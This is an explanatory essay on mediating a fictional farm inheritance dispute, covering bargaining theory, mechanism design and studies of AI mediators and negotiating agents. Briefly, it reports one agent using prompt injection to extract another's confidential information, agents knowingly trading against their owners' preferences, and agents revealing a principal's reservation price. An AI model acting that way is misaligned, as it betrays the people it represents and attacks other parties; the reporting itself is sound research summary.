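The model diagnoses 170 cases correctly, or 57 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. It takes moral wording at face value, recognising 70 percent of the conflicts of interest expressed in practical language but only 20 percent of those expressed in moral language, although the motives are the same.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose again that treating a value as a mere stake does three units of harm, and the opposite mistake does one. The model labels 15 disputes that involve values as conflicts of interests, which does 45 units of harm. It also treats 55 conflicts of interests as if they involved values, which adds 55 units and brings the total to 100. A mediator that always assumed values were involved, without reading anything, would be wrong about the 100 conflicts of interests and would also do 100 units of harm.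 With this mix of disputes, the model's diagnosis would be useless despite its 57 percent accuracy. Since nobody knows the mix in real life, the evaluator should publish the whole table.

A mediator also needs to know how far to trust each diagnosis. A model is well calibrated if, among the disputes to which it gives an 80 percent chance of involving values, about 80 percent do. Suppose a model gives each dispute in a group a 10 percent chance of involving values, but 40 percent of them do. Using the threshold of one quarter calculated earlier, the mediator would treat them all as pure conflicts of interest, even though the true rate is above the threshold and it should take values seriously in every one.

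The evaluator can measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if values are involved and 0 if not. Lower is better. For this group, the model's score is

0.4 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.33.

If the model had given a probability of 40 percent for every dispute in the group, it would have scored 0.24. Those answers still wouldn't have distinguished one dispute from another, but they would have given the mediator reason to be careful with all of them.

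Trained human mediators should take the same test. Nobody has measured how often they mistake a value disagreement for a conflict of interest, so even an accurate score for a model would not show whether Ana and Ben would be better off with a human mediator.

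## Settling a conflict of interests by bargaining

Suppose Ana decides that buying out her brother Ben would not count as selling family land, and Ben accepts that getting a fair price for his half would count as equal treatment. Their values no longer prevent a deal, but they still have to agree on a price.

Economists have proposed rules for choosing a price in this situation. The rules depend on how much each person stands to gain, which Ana and Ben both have reasons to misstate. Different rules can also produce different prices.

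### What a buyout is worth

Say an appraiser has valued the farm at $900,000. If Ana and Ben can't agree, a court will order a sale, and fees and other costs will take $60,000. Each heir would then get $420,000, which is their disagreement point.

Keeping the farm is worth $1,020,000 to Ana. This counts the house, the income and the trouble of moving, but not her principle, because it measures only her stake. If she pays Ben a price *P*, she is left with $1,020,000 − *P*. The two gains, compared with a forced sale, are

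Ana's gain = $1,020,000 − *P* − $420,000 = $600,000 − *P*

Ben's gain = *P* − $420,000.

The joint gain is $180,000 whatever the price, and any price between $420,000 and $600,000 makes both of them better off.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. For the farm, the product is

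($600,000 − *P*) × (*P* − $420,000).

The two factors always add up to $180,000, so their product is largest when they are equal. Each heir gains $90,000, and the price is $510,000.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. First find the most that each party could gain from any agreement the other would accept. Then give both the same fraction of that maximum, and make the fraction as large as possible:

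Ana's gain / Ana's maximum gain = Ben's gain / Ben's maximum gain.

Ana would do best at a price of $420,000 and Ben at $600,000, and each would gain $180,000 at their best price. Since these maximum gains are equal, their gains from the settlement must be equal too, so the price is again $510,000.

Both rules take the disagreement point as given, so they favour a party with a better outside alternative, which raises a question about neutrality.

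### When Ana can't borrow enough

Now suppose the bank will lend Ana only $480,000 and she has no other way to pay. Then she cannot pay $510,000.

The product of the gains rises with the price up to $510,000, so the best price under Nash's rule is the highest one available, $480,000. At that price, Ana gains $120,000 and Ben gains $60,000.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the gains in proportion to the new maximums. Ana could still gain $180,000, at a price of $420,000, but Ben can now gain at most $60,000. Her maximum is three times his, so her gain must be three times his. Splitting $180,000 in that proportion gives Ana $135,000 and Ben $45,000, which is three quarters of the maximum for each. The price is $420,000 + $45,000 = $465,000.

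The loan limit can change the price even when it doesn't rule out the original one. With a limit of $540,000, Nash's rule still gives $510,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives $492,000, because the limit reduces Ben's maximum gain to $120,000 and the gains must then be in the ratio 3 to 2.

| Most that Ana can pay | Nash price | Gains (Ana, Ben) | Kalai–Smorodinsky price | Gains (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
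| $600,000 or more | $510,000 | $90,000, $90,000 | $510,000 | $90,000, $90,000 |
| $540,000 | $510,000 | $90,000, $90,000 | $492,000 | $108,000, $72,000 |
| $480,000 | $480,000 | $120,000, $60,000 | $465,000 | $135,000, $45,000 |

Before choosing between the rules, a mediator should try to loosen the limit. If Ben doesn't mind the wait or the risk, he might accept $480,000 now and $30,000 from later harvests, which would bring the price back to $510,000. He might also take a field in place of some of the money.

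### The axioms behind the two rules

Each rule follows from a short list of requirements, called axioms, and the two rules share three of them. The agreement should be Pareto-optimal, meaning no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. It should be symmetric, so that swapping the parties' names changes nothing. And it should not depend on the units used to measure each party's gains. This third axiom means a mediator doesn't have to judge whether $10,000 means more to Ana than to Ben.

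Nash's fourth axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an agreement is best among many, it should stay best when some of the others become unavailable. A limit of $540,000 removes only prices that nobody was going to choose, so Nash's price doesn't change. It would seem odd to tell Ben that he must take $18,000 less because the bank refused a loan that Ana didn't need.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with one about monotonicity. Suppose Ana's best possible gain stays the same, but for every gain she might demand, the most Ben could get alongside it is at least as large as before. Then Ben should not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose that, with the $480,000 loan limit in place, a conservation fund paid Ana $2 for every dollar by which the price fell below $480,000, until her total gain reached $180,000. The heirs would have more to share, and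 no demand by Ana would leave Ben with less than before. Yet under Nash's rule the price would fall from $480,000 to $470,000, costing Ben $10,000. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky it would rise from $465,000 to $470,000.

So each rule looks unfair in some case. The mediator can calculate what an axiom implies, but not which axiom Ana and Ben should accept.

### A value disagreement inside the bargaining

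With a $480,000 loan limit, the two rules differ by $15,000. Ana can argue for $465,000 because each heir would then get the same share of the most they could have gained. Ben can answer that $480,000 already gives her twice his gain, and that he shouldn't lose even more because her bank is cautious.

Ana and Ben might still disagree about which fairness standard to use even if neither had anything to gain or lose by the answer. People who own no part of any farm have argued about these axioms for decades. By the first of the two counterfactual tests, the choice of a standard can therefore be a value disagreement, even though the dispute around it is about money. If Ana and Ben shared a standard, each would still want a better price, but they could calculate one that both had reason to accept.

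An egalitarian rule, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, also sets the price at $480,000. A utilitarian rule, which maximises the total gain, doesn't choose a price, because the total is $180,000 at any price. Ana may reject this whole approach and ask why she should pay her brother more than $450,000, half the appraised value, just because she loves the place. At $450,000, she would gain $150,000 and Ben $30,000.

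Ana and Ben may be defending whichever rule pays them more, as the typists did in the experiment on sharing a reward. To test this, the mediator can again ask Ben whether a loan limit should affect the price in another family, or which rule he would choose if he were the one who had to borrow. The $540,000 case makes the difference between the axioms easy to see.

The mediator should also point out that the choice between the rules matters much less than reaching a deal. Even under the rule each likes less, Ana does $120,000 better than in a forced sale, and Ben does $45,000 better. Announcing a single "fair price" would choose a standard for them, so the mediator should give both prices and explain the reason for each.

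### AI agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when AI agents bring different standards to a negotiation. They imagine two companies that each train a system to bargain for them, without first agreeing on the norms the systems should follow. They use "normative disagreement" to mean a difference over the principle for choosing among agreements that would benefit everyone.

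In one example, two players get nothing unless they make the same choice. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. The utilitarian rule favours B, because the total is 5 rather than 4. The egalitarian rule favours S. Nash's rule favours tossing a coin between B and S, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either choice alone.

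Some demands have no respectable principle behind them. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player could gain a point by insisting on the second option, but no impartial standard would justify it. An agent can therefore reject some demands as unreasonable and still face several reasonable ones.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents generally cooperated. In games like the one with B and S, they did somewhat worse when they had the same standard and much worse when their standards differed. In a more complicated game, some agents treated a partner's different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it.

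As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept a set of standards instead of one. When an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its own set, and it punishes only real cheating. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. Suppose Ana's agent accepts either rule and Ben's accepts only Nash's. They will settle at $480,000, and her agent's flexibility costs her $15,000. If both agents are rigid, they may end up with a forced sale and lose the whole $180,000. Each side is therefore tempted to commit in advance to the rule it prefers, as in other kinds of bargaining.

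These were small games between simple learning systems, and each agent knew exactly what its partner wanted. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this knowledge is often unrealistic. They suggest that future agents might discuss the axioms before choosing a standard. Ana and Ben could do this with a mediator, ideally before the bank tells them how much she can borrow.

### Why people misstate their gains

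Every price in the table depends on numbers the mediator has to learn from Ana and Ben. Under both rules, Ana pays less if the mediator believes she can borrow only $480,000. She also pays less if she says keeping the farm is worth $960,000 to her rather than $1,020,000, because the price with no loan limit then falls to $480,000. Ben can raise the price by claiming he would do well in a forced sale.

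In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) shows the problem with a small example. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller, and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Both can gain from a trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, whenever a trade is worthwhile, sets the price halfway between them. Consider a seller whose value is $0, and assume that the buyer is honest. If the seller tells the truth, the price will be $10 or $50, each with probability one half, for an average profit of

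0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $50 = $30.

If he claims a value of $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, for an average of

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $90 = $45.

He does better by lying, and a $100 buyer has the same reason to claim a value of $20.

The mediator can remove this temptation, but only by letting some good deals fail. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are eager to trade, and the other two types are reluctant. In Myerson's best plan, two eager people trade at $50. If only one is eager, the price is the reluctant person's value, and the mediator cancels the deal at random one time in six. An eager seller then averages $33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie. As a result, one in nine worthwhile trades never happens, and no other plan can lower that share.

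### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when an owner and a potential buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them, no procedure can guarantee that it changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. This holds if their values are independent and can lie anywhere within two overlapping ranges, so that neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. It also requires that both can refuse to take part, nobody else puts in money, and a dollar is worth the same to them whether they are winning or losing.

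The theorem covers every way of bargaining, including haggling, sealed offers and mediation. A trusted mediator could reproduce the results of any procedure by asking both people for their true values in confidence, then exaggerating for them as much as they would have themselves. So if any procedure avoided the problem, one in which both people report their values honestly would too, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no such honest procedure can.

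Suppose Ben owns a half share of the farm and Ana wants to buy it. As far as anyone else knows, his lowest acceptable price and her highest are each equally likely to be anywhere from $400,000 to $640,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that in such a case, the procedure with the largest average gains completes a deal only when Ana's highest price exceeds Ben's lowest by at least $60,000, a quarter of the range. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the less valuable ones, so only about 16 percent of the possible gains are lost.

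In one simple procedure that does this well, each side writes down a price, and if Ana's offer is higher than Ben's demand, they trade halfway between the two. In the equilibrium that does best, Ben asks for about $473,000 although he would accept $420,000, and Ana offers about $553,000 although she would pay $600,000. They settle at about $513,000, assuming she can borrow that much.

Each has misstated their limit by roughly $50,000, and they still have a deal. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a text for general readers from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explains why this is hard to prevent. A seller who asks for slightly more than her true minimum risks losing only deals that would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price in all the others.

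### What a mediator can do about it

A mediator shouldn't treat an exaggerated figure as a sign of bad faith, since ordinary bargainers exaggerate. It also shouldn't promise Ana and Ben that honesty will always serve them best, because that isn't true if the mediator splits the difference between the numbers they give.

An AI mediator should keep each side's figures secret from the other. In Myerson's best plan, an eager seller who found out that the buyer was also eager could raise his expected profit from $50 to $66.67 by claiming to be reluctant. So if the mediator even hinted at Ana's limit in its messages to Ben, he might answer less honestly.

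Documents help even more, because they leave the heirs less to misstate. A bank letter can establish what Ana can borrow, and a lawyer can estimate the costs of a court sale. The theorem applies only when it is uncertain whether any deal is possible. If the documents show that Ben would surely accept $470,000 and Ana would surely pay $475,000, the mediator can propose a price between those amounts without asking either for a secret number. The heirs may still argue over how to split the rest of the joint gain, but the buyout is no longer in doubt.

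Cancelling deals at random is much less practical. Myerson assumes that the parties follow the mediator's recommendation, but Ana and Ben could ignore a cancellation and keep talking. If they expect to, the threat of cancellation gives them no reason to be honest. A mediator whose goal is a settlement would also have trouble cancelling one.

There are other ways around the theorem. An outsider could pay people to take part, but in the farm example the payment would have to average at least $40,000, as much as the average gain from trade. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* mentions others, including markets with many buyers and sellers, but Ana is bargaining only with her brother. In the later version, Garratt and Pycia show that two people can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if the value they put on things depends enough on their wealth. Both conditions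 are plausible for an heir with most of her wealth in one farm, though a mediator would have trouble measuring them.

### AI mediators that suggest trades

When a dispute covers several issues, a mediator can also look for trade-offs. Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI does this better than a person. In each of 164 disputes over a basketball jersey, a human played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. The two argued over a refund, apologies and the negative reviews they had written about each other. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, human novices mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

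The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 mini read each message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. When the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message. The human mediators were online workers who had read much the same instructions as the AI and could earn a bonus for agreements that served both sides.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
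| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

The differences were not statistically significant. With groups this small, the AI's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 percentage points lower than the novices' to 8 points higher.

The AI mediator did suggest trade-offs more often, at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. For example, it proposed that the buyer apologise briefly and that the seller remove a review and give 20 percent store credit. The humans typically just told both sides that they would have to compromise.

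The buyer and seller often had something to trade. The simulated buyer put 57 of 100 points on getting a refund and only 14 on keeping its review online. The average seller put 39 points on refusing a refund and 30 on having the review removed. If the buyer takes down the review, it gives up 14 points and the seller gains 30, which makes a refund easier for the seller to accept.

The AI's advantage in the sellers' scores was statistically significantly larger when the two sides' priorities differed more. The corresponding result for the joint gain narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Sellers' messages also became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI stepped in. The researchers didn't establish whether the calmer tone or the suggested trades produced the higher scores.

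Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its 100 points, so they didn't have to work out what the parties wanted, and the parties couldn't mislead them about it during the talks. The experiment didn't test diagnosis, and it left out the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. It gives some evidence that an AI can turn known priorities into useful proposals, at least compared with untrained people and when another AI plays one of the parties. Trained mediators might have done much better than the novices.

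### AI agents that bargain for people

Ana and Ben might also have AI agents bargain for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which the AI company's Claude models bargained for 69 of its employees, who wanted to sell things like a snowboard and a broken folding bike. After a short interview with each employee, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone further.

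The company also ran versions of the market in which some people had its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the stronger model was worth roughly 12 or 13 percent of the price. The bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an earlier study of agents in consumer markets, reached similar conclusions about model size.

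People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 was the midpoint, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap items with colleagues, and people may watch more closely when the stakes are higher, such as when they are selling half a farm.

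Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices in that experiment, after Anthropic accounted for what people had originally asked for. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later market for books, where the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times story, adds that agents with ruthless instructions did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books that the people they represented liked less, so that everyone would get one.

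The main weakness in the book market was that the agents knew too little about their owners' preferences. After a five-minute chat, an agent could correctly predict which of two books its owner would prefer 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ana's agent might trade away the field she cares about most if it knew only her maximum price.

Some agents also give in too quickly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, compared models acting as sellers who make the first offer. Doubao 2.0 Pro closed its deals in about two rounds and captured 55 percent of the available gain, while GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 took four or five rounds and captured at least 75 percent. Agreement rates alone would not show this difference. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can also close every deal and still break all its duties to the person it represents,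 for example by revealing the lowest price that person would accept.

People who keep control may lose out too. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with an AI as adviser, coach or delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own, but people with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. There was suggestive evidence that people who let it act for them did better. *Choose Your Agent* treats the changes as a loss, which is reasonable in a game with fixed payoffs. But in a family, a person who overrides the AI may be protecting something she never told it about.

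Being represented by an AI can itself lower a person's share. In an experiment reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human earned about £0.07 more from two-player agreements than players labelled as AI. Players offered less to opponents labelled as AI, and the earnings gap was about the same when the AI was labelled as acting for a person. If Ben bargains for himself and Ana sends an AI agent, Ben may offer the agent less than he would offer Ana.

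Agents may also try to trick each other. According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and in one, an agent used hidden instructions (prompt injection) to try to make the other reveal confidential information. An AI mediator that knows both Ana's highest price and Ben's lowest would be an even better target.

If the heirs use agents of unequal strength, the mediator can't count on the heir with the weaker agent to complain, but it can compare the outcome with the prices the fairness rules give. Suppose the bank will lend Ana $480,000 and the agents settle at $430,000. This is $10,000 more than Ben would get from a forced sale, so he may be satisfied. But it is $35,000 below the Kalai–Smorodinsky price and $20,000 below half the appraised value. The mediator can show both heirs these figures before they sign.

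## Mediating when values are part of the dispute

A fair price doesn't help if one party objects to any sale. Suppose Ana can't get a bank loan to buy Ben out, and both heirs still hold to their principles. The mediator has to decide whether to start with the principles or the money, and how much, if anything, to say about the principles.

### The same issues, framed as values

Psychologists study how values affect a negotiation by giving everyone the same issues to settle and varying why they matter. In *Activating an integrative mindset improves the subjective outcomes of value-driven conflicts*, Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022) asked 253 people to play the manager of a travel company that had to agree with another company on four hotel sites from a list of twelve. Half read that their company had a code of values about sustainable travel, and half that its customers wanted nightlife.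 Both groups preferred central sites, and a simulated opponent preferred remote ones.

Over two rounds of counteroffers, people negotiating for a code of values proposed an average of 2.68 sites that neither company preferred, compared with 1.71 for people negotiating for customers. They compromised on these sites when they could have traded, with each side getting some of the sites it wanted most. The program steered everyone towards the same efficient deal, which 191 people reached. Without further help, those negotiating for values rated the experience 4.79 out of 7, compared with 5.47 for those negotiating for customers, although their deal was just as good.

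*Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* (Schuster, Majer and Trötschel, 2020) reports two earlier preregistered experiments, with 176 and 310 participants. The two sides' values differed but were not opposed, yet participants with a value to defend still saw a clash of values. This made them less satisfied with the outcome, even after the researchers allowed for how good the deal was. In both experiments, these participants avoided trade-offs and offered more compromises. In the larger one, they also got worse results, individually and jointly.

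The preference for compromise is the better supported of these findings. In the 2022 experiment, the two groups made trade-offs about equally often. The preference also seems to come not only from poor bargaining. In three experiments, Stöckli and Tanner (2014, *Are integrative or distributive outcomes more satisfactory?*) found that people negotiating about interests were happier with trades that secured what mattered most to them, while people negotiating about values tended to be happier when they had conceded something on every issue.

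Hostility doesn't fully explain the difference. In *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions*, Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen (2000) compared negotiations about interests, about what is right, and about questions with a correct answer. People negotiating about interests had the least cooperative outlook and were the most inclined to think that one side's gain was the other's loss. They nevertheless made more trade-offs and reached higher joint outcomes than either of the other groups, and a field study found the same. Perhaps people who think a question has a right answer, moral or factual, don't see it as something to trade over. But the 2022 experiment found the opposite pattern in outlook, with people who had values to defend more pessimistic about finding a solution that suited both sides.

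Harinck and De Dreu (2004), in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements*, also varied time pressure. People with plenty of time got stuck early more often than people under time pressure. Getting stuck made those negotiating about interests switch to looking for terms that served both sides, but it did not have this effect on those negotiating about values. So a mediator can let Ana and Ben stay stuck on a price for a while, but it shouldn't expect a deadlock over values to make them more inventive.

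People also experience the two kinds of conflict differently. Illes describes experiments from 2012 in which Kouzakova and colleagues presented the same disagreement as being about either values or resources. When it was presented as being about values, people felt more personally involved and saw less common ground with their opponent. Related work found that value conflicts produced heart and circulation responses typical of threat, while resource conflicts produced responses typical of a challenge.

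Because the issues stayed the same, these studies show that the framing has an effect. They are weaker evidence about people like Ana, who have held a conviction for decades, because the travel managers got their values from a page of instructions. The researchers also measured success in points, but a person who accepts fewer points to protect a principle may be getting what she wants.

### Anger and its limits

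Negotiators often give way to an angry opponent. Harinck and Van Kleef (2012), in *Be hard on the interests and soft on the values*, found that this happens in conflicts about interests but not in conflicts about values. People considered anger less fair when the issue was a value, and were more likely to retaliate or escalate. Ana may agree to an earlier closing date if Ben gets angry about it, but she will probably refuse to concede if he gets angry about her attachment to the land.

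Anger can do harm even in a dispute over interests. Jang and Bottom (2022), in *Tactical anger in negotiation*, note that many experiments on the subject use scripted angry messages. When they had two real people negotiate, anger generally reduced trust and made the parties carry out the deal less well. Ana and Ben may be dealing with each other for years, so even if anger gets Ben an earlier closing date, it could hurt him later.

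Mediators get angry too, although they are trained not to. One mediator whom Illes and her colleagues interviewed said that an angry outburst had worked very well. Illes then tested this in two experiments. Anger from a mediator with no power to decide the case made disputants more willing to compromise. But angry mediators also made disputants push harder for their own solutions, and disputants rated them as less moral and less competent than calm ones. An AI mediator would have an extra problem, since Ana and Ben would have good reason to think its anger was staged.

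### How often mediation succeeds

The best-known success rates for international mediation come from Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston's 1996 work. According to Illes, they found that it succeeded in 70 percent of disputes over resources and 50.4 percent of disputes over ideology.

The gap fits the experiments, but it doesn't show that values caused the failures. The disputes weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and states that fight over ideology may also have longer wars or less to offer each other. Most disputes are mixed, so deciding what each was mainly about took judgment. The rate for ethnic disputes was 66.7 percent, close to the rate for resources, even though ethnic disputes often involve identity and deep convictions. A conflict between governments also differs greatly from a quarrel between an heir on a farm and her brother. A mediator can reasonably expect a dispute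 about values to be harder than one about money, but shouldn't tell Ana and Ben that their chances are 50.4 percent.

### Values first or interests first

The mediator could have Ana and Ben discuss what land and fairness mean to them before anyone mentions terms, or it could leave the principles aside and begin with the house, the dates and the cash. *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution* (Druckman, Broome and Korper, 1988) compared these approaches in negotiations where the parties differed in both values and interests. In one condition, pairs worked on understanding each other's values beforehand. In another, they concentrated on their interests separately from their values. In the third, their interests followed directly from their values, but they did not discuss those values beforehand.

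The first two approaches both produced more agreements than the third and left people with a better view of the negotiation. Pairs who had discussed values first were also more cooperative in moving from their opening positions. The third approach is therefore the one to avoid, though most families would fall into it by themselves. Ana would argue about closing dates as if each date were a judgment of her parents' life's work, and nobody would ask her about that.

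Discussing values first may have helped because the participants got to know and like one another, rather than because they understood each other's values. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Value differences and conflict resolution*, reducing either familiarity or liking between negotiators made them less willing to compromise. Ana and Ben have known each other all their lives, so they have less familiarity to gain, but the discussion may help them regain some liking for each other.

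For the farm, starting with values is probably better. The two approaches are about equally good at producing agreements, so the choice can depend on how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do, and an unnecessary session on values usually does less harm than an insult. The case for starting with interests is stronger when a deadline is close or when both heirs ask for it.

### Steering the talk away from values

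A mediator could keep values out of the conversation altogether. Illes reports that Kouzakova and colleagues' results support this, because people felt less personally involved and saw more common ground when the same disagreement was about resources rather than values. In a dispute over the environment, for example, the mediator might ask whether the two sides have different budgets and work on that difference instead.

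This would appeal to a mediator trying to reach a settlement, but the experiments changed what people believed the disagreement was about. They didn't test what happens when a mediator avoids discussing a conviction that somebody still holds. Ana may politely go along with the change of subject, agree on a price and a date, and then refuse to sign. Or she may sign and then not speak to her brother for ten years. Ben also naturally talks about this dispute in terms of money, so a conversation about nothing else would tend to favour him.

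The mediation scholar Hugo Prein gives nearly the opposite advice. He says mediators should encourage parties to tell each other about their differing views. Illes notes that nobody has tested this on value conflicts. It might make people's convictions more prominent and harden their positions. Prein also advises mediators to let parties agree to disagree when nothing else works. Ana and Ben can agree to disagree about the principle, but they still have to settle whether to sell the farm.

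Whether the mediator steers the conversation toward practical matters should depend on its diagnosis. If Ana's answers suggest that she would accept a sale once she had somewhere to live, talking about houses addresses the real dispute, and a debate about ancestors would only give her more to defend. If she would still object with a house of her own, the mediator should discuss her principle first. It can then tell her that it is changing the subject and ask whether she has anything left to say. This takes a minute and gives her a chance to object before she agrees to terms she can't live with.

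### What nineteen mediators do

The interviews by Illes and her colleagues show how little practitioners agree. They wrote to 53 registered Dutch mediators and interviewed the 19 who were willing and available, asking each to recall a case about values. Most of the cases involved divorced parents, neighbours or people who worked together. The mediators named 66 techniques. Fourteen of the 19 mentioned listening, summarising and asking follow-up questions, but many other techniques each came from only two or three people.

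They also named 15 techniques that might do harm in a value conflict, nine of which were already in use. Two of those nine are listing the parties' concerns or interests, which nine mediators mentioned, and asking people to take the other side's perspective, which four mentioned. The 15 also include the "paradox intervention", in which the mediator exaggerates how hopeless the dispute is in the hope that the parties will protest that it's not that bad. One mediator avoided this because the parties were already exaggerating enough.

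The list consists of professional opinions, and some items rest on one person's guess about what would have happened. One mediator thought that pure negotiation techniques would have failed because people refuse to yield when they suspect they must bargain over a value. Another thought that transformative mediation, which explores why an issue matters so much to each person, would have made both sides cling to their norms. Based on answers like these, Illes and her colleagues proposed that a mediator should address the values but not "over-address" them.

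That is sensible but hard to apply without knowing how much is too much. An AI mediator is probably more likely to ask too much than too little, because it never gets tired and could question Ana about the meaning of land for hours. The diagnostic questions about changing places and strangers' orchards are a form of perspective taking, so the mediator should ask them in a private session and stop when the answers can no longer affect what it does. In the joint sessions, it could let each heir explain the principle once, have the other restate it as Rapoport proposed, and then move on.

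The interviews also show that parties may reject an outside expert. One mediator brought in an accountant and another a child psychologist, and both found that it helped. But a third recalled a dispute inside a strict religious group, where a lawyer who was also a preacher offered to step in. The members replied that "we already have a lawyer and his name is Jesus". Ana might welcome an appraiser, but if the mediator brought in an ethicist to tell her what the farm ought to mean to her, she would probably ask them both to leave.

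### Warning the parties about court

Three of the mediators mentioned threatening to end the mediation, and one mentioned threatening the parties with court. Both threats are partly about money, so research on taboo trades suggests they should backfire when a value is at stake. But the mediators who used them tended to report good results.

Illes and her colleagues offer several explanations. People may hate losing what they have already spent on the mediation, or fear that a judge will give them something worse. The threat also gives them an excuse, since people who feel forced to concede can do so without feeling that they have betrayed their values. Or the parties may have had a conflict over resources all along and presented it as one about values. A mediator who used the threat to test for this last possibility would find the result hard to interpret, because Ana might give in either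 because she never meant what she said or because a judge frightens her.

Research on bargaining games suggests that pressure from a third party works best in disputes that are easier to settle. In a 1976 experiment, more forceful intervention produced more agreements when the two sides' demands were modest. When their demands were high, they settled more often without a third party. Illes, who reviews this work, points out that the games were about scarce resources, and that people defending their values usually have high demands and a strong need to save face.

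In two experiments on value conflicts, Illes compared mediators who warned about the cost of going to court with mediators who warned that the parties would lose control of the outcome. The warning about control may have motivated people to continue the mediation, although the effect depended on which disputant had more power. The warning about cost made people less inclined to avoid the conflict. Neither result is strong enough to base a procedure on.

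Ana and Ben need to know what a court would do, and the mediator can tell them without making it a threat. It should tell both heirs the same thing, as accurately as it can. Ana may care less about the $60,000 in costs than about who buys the land and what they build on it, which a judge who orders a sale will probably not consider. The mediator should also remember that some people want a judge to decide. If Ana believes that signing a deed of sale would be a betrayal, she may prefer to have a court decide for her, even if she gets less.

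### Affirming the other party

Asking people to think well of their opponent has some experimental support. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?* (Harinck and Druckman, 2017), 127 pairs negotiated over either resources or values. Some pairs first affirmed the other party by thinking about that person's good qualities. Others received an intervention stressing a shared identity or the costs of negotiating, and a control group received none.

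Overall, pairs with a value conflict reached lower joint outcomes than pairs with a conflict over resources, but after affirmation they reached higher ones. Stressing what the two sides had in common did not raise joint outcomes in value conflicts. This matters for a mediator because a well-meaning outsider would probably start by telling Ana and Ben "you're still family."

Harinck and Druckman suggest that affirmation works by making people less defensive about their opinions and more attentive to their own interests. The evidence is thin, however, because the 127 pairs were spread over eight conditions, with only about 16 pairs in each.

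In a second study, *Values and interests* (2019), Harinck and Druckman varied whether the affirmation was explicit or implicit, and whether the mediator was directive or facilitative. A directive mediator pushes the parties towards a settlement, while a facilitative one guides the conversation and leaves the terms to them. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator gave the best joint outcomes. Explicit affirmation with a facilitative mediator also seemed to do well, but this was only a tendency in the data. Harinck and Druckman think the style of affirmation has to fit the mediator's, which would mean a mediator can't simply add a compliment exercise to whatever else it does.

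Schuster and colleagues doubt that everyone would go along with such an exercise, especially in a professional dispute, and tested a less personal alternative. Before the bargaining over hotel sites, some participants read a short expert tip that told them to be collaborative, curious and creative. The tip removed most of the gap in satisfaction among people who reached the efficient deal. Those with values to defend now rated the negotiation 5.22 out of 7, compared with 5.32 for those with customers to please. They also became more willing to see their opponent as a person of equal worth. But they offered no more trade-offs than before, so the mediator would still have to propose the efficient deal.

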